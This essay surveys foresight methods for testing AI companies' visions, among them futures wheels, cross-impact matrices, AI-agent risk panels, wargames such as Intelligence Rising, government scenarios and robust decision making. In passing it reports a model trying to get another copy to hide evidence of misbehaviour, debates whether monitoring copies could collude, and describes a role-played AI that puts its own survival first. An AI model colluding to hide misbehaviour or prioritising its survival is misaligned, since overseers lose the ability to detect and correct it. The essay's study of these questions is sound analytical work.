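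Barak also argues that if AI is reliable enough for national security work or for building its own successor, companies should be able to make it safe enough for the public. Errors are also more likely to go unnoticed in secret settings. This is a good argument about accidents but a weaker one about misuse, because AI that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to an attacker. His employer sells wide access to AI, so the claim deserves extra scrutiny.

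Unlike human inspectors, the AI monitors in his oversight proposal could read vast numbers of secret documents, report only what their rules allow, and then have their memories erased. This could shorten the delays between an agency's mistake and a legislature's response. But whoever controls the rules could use the same monitors against journalists or political opponents, so a second pre-mortem should start with that risk.

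### Where readers disagreed

Barak doesn't believe a democracy would let AI create a permanent underclass, because voters in economic pain would force the government to act. One reader replied that governments often do the opposite of what most people want, and that a company with the best AI could assign a hundred AI assistants to study each member of Congress and write a bill to suit them all. Barak answered that politicians have much less freedom when voters feel the effects every day, as with gas prices.

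That is a good answer for a sudden collapse in incomes. It works less well for the imaginary country, where voters would have no hardship to complain about until the government or the companies used their new advantage.

Readers also challenged Barak's view of misalignment. He thinks today's models misbehave in ways connected to the task they were given and don't secretly pursue goals of their own, so one copy can monitor another without the two conspiring. A reader objected that an AI told to maximize profits could take power from its creators in order to raise profits. Another cited incidents in which a model tried to get another copy to hide evidence of misbehavior. Barak replied that such collusion isn't widespread and that finding the incidents is a good sign for monitoring. Finding them does show that monitoring can work, but we can't tell from the detected incidents how many went undetected.

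Barak tells readers not to take 2030 literally, and one reader made the smaller complaint that without a date nobody can ever prove the predictions wrong. If Mitchell, Russo and Pennington were right that certainty matters more than the imagined time, a pre-mortem loses little by leaving the date open. But anyone who uses its list of causes as warning signs has to set a date by which each one should have appeared.

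## Can consequences be traced outward step by step, and can AI help?

A futures wheel is a diagram that maps the direct effects of a change, then the effects of those effects. The change can be a complete success, whereas a pre-mortem starts from a failure and looks for its causes. *The Futures Wheel* (Glenn, 2021) explains how to draw one, which takes only paper and a pen. Glenn invented the method in 1971 as a graduate student in education.

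### Ring by ring

A group writes a trend or event in the middle of a page, and the leader asks what necessarily goes with it. The group writes each answer at the end of a short spoke, and these answers form the first ring. The leader then tells the group to forget the item in the middle and asks for the most likely effects of each item in the first ring. Two or three answers for each item make up the second ring, and the group can continue to a third.

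Suppose the middle of the page reads "Every student has an excellent AI tutor." The first ring might include "Students learn faster" and "Schools employ fewer teachers." The group now sets the tutor aside and thinks only about schools with fewer teachers. In the second ring, fewer adults are around to notice a neglected child, and fewer young people train to teach. In the third, a school that wants to return to ordinary classes can't find the staff because too few people have trained. The group has found a way schools could come to depend on the tutor even if it never gives a bad lesson.

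Some groups write everything down quickly and edit later. Others follow a "rule of unanimity" and add an effect only if everyone finds it plausible. This keeps out wild speculation, but it also lets any participant, including an employee of the company that sells the tutor, block an effect from being added.

Glenn noticed that economists tend to list economic effects and neglect the rest, so he designed a second version in which the group has to look for effects in areas chosen beforehand, such as politics, culture and the environment. A finished wheel can also show loops, as when new highways bring more drivers, who cause congestion, which leads to more highways. Contradictory effects can be useful too. A wheel about software at the US National Security Agency included both "more control" and "less control", which showed that the outcome depended on how managers reacted.

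The wheel's main weakness is that it shows neither when an effect would happen nor how likely it is. Suppose each step is 50 percent likely once the previous one has happened. An effect in the third ring then has a chance of only

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent,

though it looks as solid on paper as an effect in the first. But a wheel has many effects in its outer ring. With ten of them at the ends of separate chains, the chance that at least one happens is

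1 − (1 − 0.125)¹⁰ ≈ 74 percent.

So a tester can doubt each item in the outer ring and still expect at least one to cause harm. This calculation assumes that the ten effects are independent, which is rarely true.

### How one event changes the odds of another

Cross-impact analysis estimates how one event would change the probability of another. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966, and Gordon recounts in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994) that it was first used in a promotional game that an aluminum company gave away. Each card described a future event, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how much more or less likely it made other events. Computers now run such games many times and count how often each event happens.

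Three events from the tutor wheel can serve as an example: schools halve their teaching staff, one company comes to supply most tutors, and few people train to teach. If all three happen, a school that is unhappy with its tutor can neither switch to a good rival nor go back to teachers. Suppose experts give each event a 20 percent chance if neither of the others happens, then estimate how each event would change the chances of the others. The numbers are invented, and they are identical to keep the arithmetic short.

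| If this happens | Chance that schools halve their staff | Chance that one company supplies most tutors | Chance that few people train to teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the others | 20 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Schools halve their staff | – | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| One company supplies most tutors | 50 percent | – | 50 percent |
| Few people train to teach | 50 percent | 50 percent | – |

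Each increase has a reason. For example, young people avoid a profession that is cutting jobs, and a school that can't find teachers has to manage with fewer. A school with few teachers has nobody to compare tutors, so it buys the most popular one.

To combine the effects, the method converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). A chance of 20 percent means odds of 0.25, and a chance of 50 percent means odds of 1, so each event multiplies the odds of the others by four. Once two events have happened, the odds of the third are 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4, or 80 percent. The chance of all three is therefore

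0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 8 percent,

compared with 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, if the events were unrelated. The trap is ten times as likely as it would seem to someone who treated the events separately. Yet the chance of each event, averaged over the orders in which the computer could decide them, rises only from 20 to about 27 percent. The wheel would show three modest risks on different spokes and nothing to connect them.

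The matrix can also test a remedy. A law that prevented any company from supplying most schools would make the trap impossible. It would lower the chance of each of the other two events only from 27 to 23 percent, so someone who looked only at those numbers might think the law achieved little.

Experts often have the other events in mind when they give their first estimates, and their answers then have to fit together. In Gordon's example, one event has a 50 percent chance and another has 60 percent. Out of 100 imagined futures, the first happens in 50 and the second in 60, so both must happen in at least ten. In general,

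(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A if B) ≤ P(A) / P(B),

which here means that the first event has a chance of between 17 and 83 percent if the second happens. An expert who says zero has made a mistake somewhere, and finding it is one of the main benefits of the exercise.

The check can pass estimates that contradict each other as ordinary probabilities. In Gordon's sample matrix for the chemical industry, a boom in plastics raises the chance of government intervention from 20 to 30 percent, and intervention lowers the chance of the boom from 15 to 10 percent. Both estimates pass the check, and they make sense as statements about causes, because more plastic leads to regulation and regulation discourages plastic. But if they are read as ordinary probabilities, the first means that both events happen in 4.5 of every 100 futures, and the second means that they do in only 2. Experts need to know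 whether they are estimating a causal effect or an ordinary probability.

The method is also tedious. With n events, experts have to make n² − n judgments, which is 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty. Gordon warns that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high." Even then, the judgments cover only pairs of events. In the tutor example, nobody estimated how two events together would affect the third; the 80 percent came from a formula. The chance of all three is 5 percent if the second event adds nothing to the effect of the first, and 10 percent if the two together make the third certain. Gordon adds that nobody has proved that people judge these conditional probabilities better than plain ones.

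Tracing consequences step by step is tedious, which makes AI an obvious candidate for the work. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines simulated experts with a related method to write scenarios for Germany's energy transition up to 2050. According to the paper, human panels are small and hand-picked, so their consensus may reflect group dynamics. Researchers can rerun a simulated panel many times with little extra effort to see how much its answers vary, but a panel can also give the same wrong answer every time.

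### AI agents draw the wheel

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compares futures wheels drawn by AI and by people for four AI products. The first is a chatbot companion, a kind of product already in wide use. The second is a soft toy that answers children's science questions, which companies have released in test versions. The third is a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, now in small trials. The fourth is a "Death App", which exists only as a concept and would match people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying.

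The AI agents were six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each was given a different attitude toward AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. They worked separately through three rings, and in the last they were told to list systemic consequences, meaning effects large enough to matter for markets, public health, safety or society as a whole. The agents then sorted their own results into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates.

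The researchers ran this process 30 times for each product. For the toy, the agents produced an average of 86 consequences, which were narrowed to 32 risks, or 27 without duplicates. The griefbot had the most, with 110 consequences and 58 risks, or 47 without duplicates.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople each drew wheels alone on a computer. Of these 84 people, 36 could ask AI for suggestions. Then 170 experts rated the agents' risks, and 120 others rated the people's. Seven leaders in relevant fields rated both sets of risks for the three less established products. None of the raters knew whether a risk came from AI or a person.

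| | AI agents | Experts without AI | Laypeople without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks for each product | 27 to 47 | 7 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| Share that raters called systemic | 93 percent (expert raters); about 75 percent (leaders) | From 12 percent for the griefbot to 100 percent for the Death App | At most 43 percent |
| Likelihood, out of 5 | 3.57 to 3.84 | Higher | Higher |
| Novelty, out of 5 | 2.64 to 2.99 | Mostly 1 to 2.3 | Mostly 1 to 2.3 |
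| Typical concern | Overloaded courts, uneven regulation | Changes in culture, such as less talk about death | Losing a job or one's grip on reality |

The agents found more risks than the people did, and raters judged the agents' risks to be more systemic and somewhat more novel, but less likely and less severe. When people could use AI, they listed about as many risks as the agents did, but raters still called only 43 to 63 percent of the people's risks systemic.

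Wording explains part of the gap in systemic scope. The agents were told to produce systemic consequences, and the raters were given a definition of systemic risk. An agent can make an ordinary risk sound systemic by adding "globally", as in "Traditional social support networks weaken globally." The ratings also varied a lot between raters. One leader called 58 percent of the Death App's risks systemic, and another 92 percent.

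The leaders' reasons for rejecting risks are more informative than the scores. One dismissed data breaches because they can happen with any AI product. Another doubted that griefbots could cause "a collapse of social cohesion". Still, the leaders found the agents' lists broad, and several said that reacting to a list was easier than starting from a blank page.

They also added 19 risks of their own. One leader asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being abused, and whether the school or the police would ever hear of it. The agents had warned that "child developmental monitoring becomes ineffective at scale", which might cover the same case, but the leader's question is specific enough that a toy company could act on it immediately.

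The study's main limitation is that people judged whether the risks seemed likely, and nobody checked them against later events. Such ratings favor harms that already sound plausible, so the Collingridge dilemma still applies. A panel in 1908 would hardly have rated leaded gasoline as a likely harm. High ratings therefore show that agents can describe risks that experts take seriously, which is useful, but not that agents can predict which harms will occur.

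Each case also covered a single product, whereas Amodei's vision would change medicine, work and government at the same time. A tester could draw a wheel for each of the vision's five areas and then connect them using cross-impact analysis. With 30 risks on each wheel, the tester would need to make 22,350 judgments about how each of the 150 risks affects each of the others. AI could make that many judgments, but people could check only a small sample.

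### What affected people notice

In participatory scenario writing, people whom a technology may affect write stories about a future with it, and researchers then sort the harms in the stories. For *Anticipating impacts* (2024), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger used this method in 2023 to study generative AI's effects on the news. They analyzed 119 stories from residents of the European Union: 35 news consumers, 41 content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 technology developers. Participants read about what the technology could and couldn't do, then wrote a story of at least 1,000 characters whose protagonist came from their own group. The researchers blocked pasting and removed 17 stories that showed signs of AI authorship or haste.

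All three groups wrote about lost jobs and inaccurate news. Harm to people's well-being, such as depression, addiction and ruined reputations, was common in the news consumers' stories but marginal in the others. One news consumer described a man who hears so many opinions from so many AI systems that he "doesn't know which way to turn". This harm wouldn't appear on a list of technical faults, because all the systems could be working properly.

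Two of the stories show how the same harm can look different to different people. A developer wrote that journalists who were slow to learn the new tools became "disposable" and lost their jobs. A content creator wrote about Marcos, who believes he can go on working as usual, until nobody calls him anymore. He seems to lose his work without anyone firing him, so a count of layoffs might not include him.

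These differences come partly from the instructions. The researchers chose the type of main character, and a story about someone reading the news at home has more room for distress than one about a developer at work. The participants were also mostly white and well educated, with average ages of 30 to 35, so the stories provide little evidence of how older or poorer people would see the same future.

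The laypeople in Fröhling's study also wrote about personal harm, and raters marked most of it as less than systemic. That may undervalue it, since a personal harm is large if it happens to ten million people. Fröhling and colleagues suggest starting with a single child or a grieving family and working up to institutions. Their example is photo-editing software in the 1990s. People first worried about faked pictures, but a loss of trust in journalism followed, and news organizations eventually brought in forensic teams to verify images.

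Computing researchers fairly often ask affected people for their views but rarely let them decide. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers from 2015 to early 2025 that used scenarios to explore new technologies. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to learn what people need and value, while ten papers mainly aimed to anticipate threats. In 21 papers, people only ranked options or gave feedback, usually on scenarios that experts had written. In five, they controlled the process and its outcome. In one of those five, ovaHimba participants, who belong to an Indigenous people in Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities and discussed which technologies they wanted. This is closer to what O'Sullivan asks for than OpenAI's offer of "input" is.

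The review classifies papers by who wrote the scenarios and who evaluated them, but evaluation usually means that people gave their reactions. None of the five aims it identifies is to check whether earlier scenarios came true. This may be partly because the practice is new, since 40 of the 59 papers appeared between 2022 and 2024. But the popularity of these methods is not evidence of their accuracy. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, still recommend that regulators use scenario writing to supplement assessments that have become checklists. This use is reasonable, because a scenario can add a harm to the list even if nobody knows how likely the harm is.

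Participants can also write their own visions. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where people from several sectors imagined good futures with openly available AI and then worked out how to get there. The second step revealed that some treated openness as a goal in itself and others as a means to something else. A company has usually settled such questions before the public reads its vision, so a rival vision gives the tester something to compare it with.

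### Can an AI fairly test its maker's vision?

Amodei hopes that trustworthy AI can help people anticipate the indirect effects of AI. Claude, which his company makes, would be the obvious choice for testing his own essay. But Claude's critique might be too lenient, even if no one intended that, because a company's training shapes which views its model rates as reasonable.

The Fröhling study offers indirect evidence on this problem. It used an OpenAI model to list the risks of chatbot companions and named OpenAI's ChatGPT as its example of the product. The model still listed overreliance, weaker social skills and worse mental health care, among other harms. In a pilot without assigned attitudes, more than 90 percent of the consequences in the last ring were risks, so this model had no general tendency to praise AI.

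Of the four products, the chatbot had the lowest risk scores for severity and novelty. The most likely explanation is that companion chatbots are familiar and researchers have already documented their risks. But the study wasn't designed to detect favoritism, and the model was judging a type of product, not its own maker's plan for the world.

A more obvious slant is that several of the agents' "risks" are obstacles to AI, including "slower deployment of innovative mental health AI solutions" and "Global AI technology adoption is severely hindered". A tester who treats slower AI adoption as a harm has already accepted much of the vision being tested. The instructions may have encouraged these answers, since their definition of a systemic consequence mentioned international markets.

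The agents also identified no environmental risks. The researchers tried three models from OpenAI and Meta, and environmental consequences were almost entirely absent from the output of all three. A tester who relied on any of these models could read Altman's plan for robots that build datacenters and never ask about land, water or pollution. Comparing the models wouldn't have revealed the gap, because all three had it. The two human leaders who assessed the toy did point out that it could add to electronic waste.

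The agents' assigned attitudes also affected the results. Pessimistic agents produced mostly risks, while optimistic ones produced more benefits. A company could therefore get a reassuring result by choosing optimistic agents, and a critic could just as easily get an alarming one by choosing pessimistic agents. Readers can't interpret the number of risks without seeing the agents' instructions.

Favoritism could be tested directly. Researchers could write a new vision, present it to a model many times, and change only the name of the company that supposedly wrote it. If the model found fewer or milder risks under its maker's name, the name would be the cause. This wouldn't work for well-known essays, which a model may recognize even without a name. For those, researchers could have the models of two companies, A and B, each test both companies' visions, and calculate

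combined favoritism = (A's model on B's vision + B's model on A's vision) − (A's model on A's vision + B's model on B's vision).

Suppose A's model finds 20 serious risks in A's vision and 30 in B's, while B's model finds 28 in A's and 32 in B's. The result is (30 + 28) − (20 + 32) = 6. The calculation accounts for one model being stricter or one vision being riskier, but it can't show which model is biased or detect a bias in favor of AI companies in general.

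People who test their own work have similar problems. Barnett and colleagues cite a study of model cards, which describe an AI model and its performance. Writing the cards prompted developers to think about the ethics of their decisions, but the developers recorded only the decisions they considered ethical. Outsiders can at least rerun a test done by an AI with different instructions, which they can't do with a company's private meeting.

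Pérez-Ortiz (2024) argues in *From Prediction to Foresight* that AI should support policymakers' judgment without replacing it, and warns that forecasts can help bring about what they predict. If many governments used the same few models to imagine the future, they might all prepare for the same scenario. Fröhling and colleagues add that easy access to AI suggestions could discourage people from exploring their own ideas, and that models mostly recombine risks people have already described.

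A simple precaution is to have testers draw their own wheel before they see the AI's. The organizer can then compare the two and keep a list of the consequences the testers found without help. If that list gets shorter from one year to the next, the testers may be losing that skill by relying on AI.

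## Does the vision hold up in role-play and under different futures?

In a tabletop exercise on Amodei's coalition of democracies, somebody plays China and has to decide how to respond to falling behind. Someone drawing a futures wheel can skip that decision by writing "China falls behind" on a spoke and moving on. Testers can also keep the vision the same and change the world around it to find out which futures its promises depend on.

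### How the games work

Researchers from several universities designed the role-play game *Intelligence Rising* to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions about AI, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Usually 8 to 12 people play, in four teams. Two teams play governments, normally the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent.

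Each turn covers two years. A team chooses any two policy actions it can think of and divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", where basic advances unlock more powerful ones. The teams decide without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep their actions secret. A facilitator works out what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and soft power. New AI products also cause problems, such as disinformation, which lower a score for global stability if nobody deals with them. Transformative AI is at the top of the tree, and a team that builds it rolls dice to learn whether it is safe.

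The AI Futures Project's exercise moves faster and gives the AI a player of its own. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen people, including a US president, a chief of staff and one person who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario that itself drew on about 25 such exercises. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values, which produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Adler points out that a person playing a superintelligence will make worse plans than a real superintelligence would, a limit that no rule can remove.

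### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games of Intelligence Rising, almost 200 hours of play, from September 2020 to July 2024. It relies on the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the review. They had completed post-game forms for only 17 of the games. Each facilitator listed what they had noticed, and the three then sorted their lists into common patterns in a discussion led by a colleague who had not run any games. The review therefore gives few exact counts and instead describes events as happening "often" or "in quite a few games".

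No team in any game delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew about the risks. Players who ran companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, then cut corners near the end.

The result that matters most for Amodei's strategy is that, in quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader, for example with a cyber operation, to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. Careful safety work by the leader often didn't prevent this. A government that expected to live permanently under its rival's values had reason to fight even if the rival's AI was perfectly safe. The facilitators came to think that success depends on an agreement that both democratic and non-democratic governments will keep their autonomy. Amodei's coalition offers benefits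 to countries that support it, but a country that refuses needs a believable promise that the coalition will leave it alone.

Such promises were hard to keep in the games. In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose not to. Players representing governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared, and global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Games went better when states coordinated or paused before the last stage of AI development. In almost every game, at least one player pushed for safety.

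### What a player's choice can show

Some of these results come from the game's rules. The designers deliberately made companies race ahead unless governments act early, so slow governments are partly an assumption of the game. When the American team tries to nationalize a company, the facilitator may require an extra dice roll to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. If China then nationalizes its companies more easily, that result reflects the designers' beliefs about China and isn't new evidence about it.

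The decision to deploy is more informative, because players were free to wait. But players don't have to live with the results of deploying dangerous AI, as a president would, and they don't have a president's generals, lawyers and months of briefings. They may also take risks because a game has to end. The games show that reasonable people with these goals and this information can persuade themselves to deploy, but not how often a real government would. Someone who defends the vision should be able to say what would make a real government choose differently.

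Changing one role and playing again can reveal a critical assumption. One person who has played two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise described them online. In a version similar to Plan A from *AI 2040*, a capable American government that feared AI led a pause, and the human players won easily. In the other version, China had the capable government that feared AI, but it had little to offer an American government that wasn't interested in a deal, and the AI systems won easily. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that the plan's success depends partly on which government wants it.

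Playing the same scenario with different people helps to separate the effects of the situation from those of the players' personalities. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organization RAND ran four times, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours advising the US president during an enormous cyberattack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system that nobody controlled, so they kept asking for a way to find out quickly who was responsible. Many also wanted backup systems for essential services, which a hospital that can't work without AI would lack.

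Groups that a vision leaves out can run their own wargames. *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement tested their strategies in Warsaw in September 2025. In the game, moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly overrode the leaders' efforts, and mass campaigns struggled once governments started cracking down on unrest. People who plan to protect workers or patients by organizing them later could test their plans the same way.

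Most of these games end at about the point where an optimistic vision begins. A game meant to find the harms of success has to start there, with diseases cured, the coalition in the lead and most tax revenue coming from a few AI companies. The players could include a finance minister, the head of one of those companies and a union leader whose members no longer have jobs. If the company threatens to leave, the minister has to decide what to give up to keep it.

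### Five futures from the British government

A game follows one path at a time. To compare several, British officials can use the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June. It starts from six "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that matter a great deal and that nobody can predict with confidence:

- capability, or how far AI improves and at which tasks;
- distribution, or how many companies and countries have the best AI and who can afford it;
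- security, or whether AI stays under control and how badly people misuse it;
- adoption, or how widely people use AI and how much they let it do alone;
- labor displacement, or whether AI replaces workers or helps them;
- global cooperation.

Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The scores are relative, so even a 1 for capability means AI much better than today's. Six uncertainties would give 64 combinations even if each could only be scored 1 or 5. For an earlier edition with five uncertainties, the office began with 32 combinations, removed those that made no sense, and had experts vote on the remaining 13 to choose five. The new edition separates labor displacement from adoption, because people could use AI everywhere without losing their jobs.

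The scenarios leave out new British policies so that officials can add one and ask how it would perform. The table does this for a British version of the public fund that OpenAI proposed. The last column is an inference from the scenarios.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | What happens to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, AI adds little to growth, and job losses are mostly in junior roles | There is little to share, but fewer people need it |
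| Open Frontier | Progress slows, many companies and countries compete, and misuse is widespread | Leading AI companies lose value, so the fund needs income from other businesses |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms | It works well, with both profits and wages to tax |
| Transformation Economy | AI replaces many office workers, and most of the profits go abroad | Many people need it, but Britain has trouble taxing the profits |
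| Take-Off | AI beats experts at nearly everything, the US controls access, and AI systems hide their goals | There may be plenty of money, but Britain doesn't control where it comes from |

The fund works least well in Transformation Economy, one of the futures where people would need it most. An American government might manage much better, because it would have access to many of the profits. Anyone who promises that "everyone" will share in the gains therefore needs to specify which countries' citizens that includes.

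Some harms appear even in Slow Burn, the mildest future, where AI companions have become friends, therapists and romantic partners to many young people, who are less motivated to form human relationships. The Government Office for Science warns, however, that its six uncertainties don't focus on social effects such as loneliness, so a tester who cares about such effects has to add them.

### Another five

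*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios explore whether AI that does AI research leads to very fast progress, and whether one dominant actor or several control the technology. In Plateau, AI runs into technical limits. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. The other three are Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off.

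The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine, each a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else. Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The researchers removed the implausible and less relevant ones, grouped the rest, and revised the stories with help from 20 experts who did not work for AI companies.

The British scenarios treat jobs as a separate uncertainty, whereas the think tank left job losses out of its nine factors because they follow largely from what AI can do. A promise about wages is therefore easier to test with the British set. The think tank's stories run year by year and split at a specific event, which helps show when a promise could fail. In Plateau, that event is an attempt in 2027 to train a much larger model. If it disappoints, investors lose money but people gradually learn to use AI well.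 The ending is worse if it succeeds, because a rival soon gives away a model nearly as good, hackers remove its safeguards, and cyberattacks overwhelm small companies and local governments.

The futures that a set of scenarios leaves out also affect the result. The Centre for Future Generations excluded futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models for free and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought misuse was more useful for policymakers to study, though it didn't consider these futures unlikely. A vision of openly shared AI would do badly when tested against the Centre's scenarios, mainly because of that choice. Scenarios can also become outdated. In the Plateau scenario, progress has stalled by late 2026, but by then AI was solving famous problems in mathematics.

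Neither set of scenarios comes with probabilities. The scenarios were chosen for variety, so a promise that holds up in four out of five doesn't therefore have an 80 percent chance of coming true.

### When institutions set the pace

The British scenarios generally assume that people will use AI more as it improves. The Government Office for Science concedes that law, culture or the way organizations work could keep adoption low even if AI is very capable, but none of its five scenarios describes that future. Most optimistic visions leave it out as well.

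Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe something close to it in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they don't expect the effects to be small. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process of people and organizations changing how they work. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged whole buildings and retrained their workers.

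Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated this position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still think that how fast society changes will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's abilities. A tester can ask what would happen to a vision if they were right without deciding whether they are.

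Promises about speed shrink the most. Suppose that finding a drug takes five years and getting it approved takes seven and a half, in line with Amodei's figure for the regulatory process. If AI makes the first step ten times as fast and the second doesn't change, the total falls from

5 + 7.5 = 12.5 years to 0.5 + 7.5 = 8 years.

That is about 1.6 times as fast, not ten times. Patients could eventually receive ten times as many new drugs a year, but only if regulators and hospitals could handle that many. Growth of 20 percent a year in poor countries would be even harder to reach, because it depends on governments, banks and builders all changing quickly.

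Several harms also shrink if AI takes effect slowly. If companies take decades to replace workers, people keep their bargaining power longer and have time to set up a public fund while governments still need their taxes. A country that is behind in AI has less reason to attack if its rival's lead takes many years to affect armies and factories.

Other harms don't shrink, because they don't depend on institutions changing. Nobody has to approve an AI companion before a lonely teenager starts to confide in it. The Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. This growth is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since someone can use a chatbot every week in an office that works as it did before. But it means harms from personal use could arrive years before the benefits that depend on hospitals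 and regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor think discrimination, inequality and surveillance would matter more in such a future than catastrophes would.

Preparing for the wrong future can also do harm. A government that expected superintelligence within three years might allow only a few trusted companies to build advanced AI. If change then took thirty years, those companies would be protected from competitors for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions for this reason, and prefer making society more resilient to misuse and accidents.

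### Which policy would people regret least?

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a policy when people can't agree on how likely each future is. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) set it out at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in many futures, even if another would do better in the likeliest one. A common measure is regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy available for that future:

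regret = best result in that future − result of this policy.

Suppose a school district has excellent AI tutors and must decide what to do about its teachers. The numbers are invented and show the benefit in millions of dollars a year compared with today, with the regret in parentheses.

| Policy | Tutors stay cheap | The price jumps once schools depend on tutors | Schools need 15 years to use tutors well | Largest regret |
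|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the teaching staff now | 100 (0) | −50 (90) | −20 (30) | 90 |
| Keep the teachers and add tutors | 60 (40) | 40 (0) | 10 (0) | 40 |

Halving the staff is the better policy if everything goes as promised, but its largest regret is more than twice as high. The table can also show how confident the district would have to be to choose it. Let p be the chance that tutors stay cheap, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The policies have the same average result when

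100p − 35(1 − p) = 60p + 25(1 − p), so p = 0.6.

The school board doesn't need to agree on the exact probability. It only has to discuss whether the chance is above 60 percent.

The method's main use is to improve the policies. The district could let the staff shrink only as teachers retire and sign a ten-year contract that fixes the price. If this policy scored 85, 30 and 5 in the three futures, its regrets would be 15, 10 and 5, all fairly low. In a real study, analysts use a computer to test each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, then look for what the failures have in common.

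The answer still depends on which futures are listed. If the district had left out the price jump, the largest regret would be 30 for halving the staff and 40 for keeping it, so the board would have chosen to halve the staff, the policy that leaves it trapped if the price jumps.

### Choosing signposts

Once a district has a policy, it needs to know when the policy has stopped making sense. Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues developed at RAND for the US Army, is designed for this. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar has planners list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that the plan depends on and that could plausibly fail during its lifetime. For each of these, they choose signposts that would show it failing, "shaping actions" to make failure less likely, and "hedging actions" to prepare for it.

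The district's plan assumes that schools could go back to human teachers if the tutors proved harmful. A shaping action would be to pay for places in teacher training, and a hedging action would be to keep lessons that work without a tutor. The number of qualified teachers in the area is an obvious signpost, but the district has to set the warning level high enough to leave time to act:

warning level = minimum needed + yearly loss × years needed to respond.

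Suppose a district needs 600 teachers for ordinary classes, loses 50 a year, and takes four years to train new ones. The warning level is then 600 + 50 × 4 = 800. If the district waited until it had only 600 teachers to start training more, it would have 400 by the time the first new ones qualified.

A signpost also has to look different in different futures. The British scenarios have a market correction in 2028 in both Slow Burn, where progress slows while the world stays fairly safe, and Open Frontier. A fall in the value of AI companies therefore wouldn't help officials work out which of the two to prepare for. Whether defenses are keeping up with cyberattacks would be a more useful signpost, because they generally do in Slow Burn and don't in Open Frontier.

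People outside the AI companies must be able to observe the sign. The Centre for Future Generations defines many of its factors precisely enough to use as signposts, including AI raising American unemployment by at least five percentage points and AI making AI research at least three times as fast. Anyone can look up the unemployment rate, but economists would have to estimate how much of the rise AI had caused, and by then many people would have lost their jobs. The speed of research would give an earlier warning, but as Gruetzemacher and colleagues note, AI research has become much more secretive. A government that wanted to use this signpost would first have to require companies to report how much AI was speeding up their research.

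Early warning signs tend to be unreliable, so it makes sense to pair them with more reliable signs that appear later. A drop in applications for teacher training could trigger a review, while a fall below 800 qualified teachers would require the district to start hiring. The district should write down both responses before it buys the tutors. It could also let parents enforce them in court, since a school board that has already spent the savings will have a reason to lower the threshold.

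## How reliable are these methods?

A school district that sets its signposts in advance will learn whether its own plan is failing. Learning whether stress tests work in general takes longer, because somebody has to compare many lists of predicted harms with what later happened. That comparison would show how many of the harms that occurred were on the lists, how many predictions were false alarms, and whether about a fifth of the events rated 20 percent likely took place. Evaluators would also need to find out whether anyone made a different decision because of the tests.

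The first two aims conflict. Suppose a tester lists 40 harms, and ten serious harms later occur, eight of them on the list. Then

share of harms caught = 8 / 10 = 80 percent,

share of warnings that were false = 32 / 40 = 80 percent.

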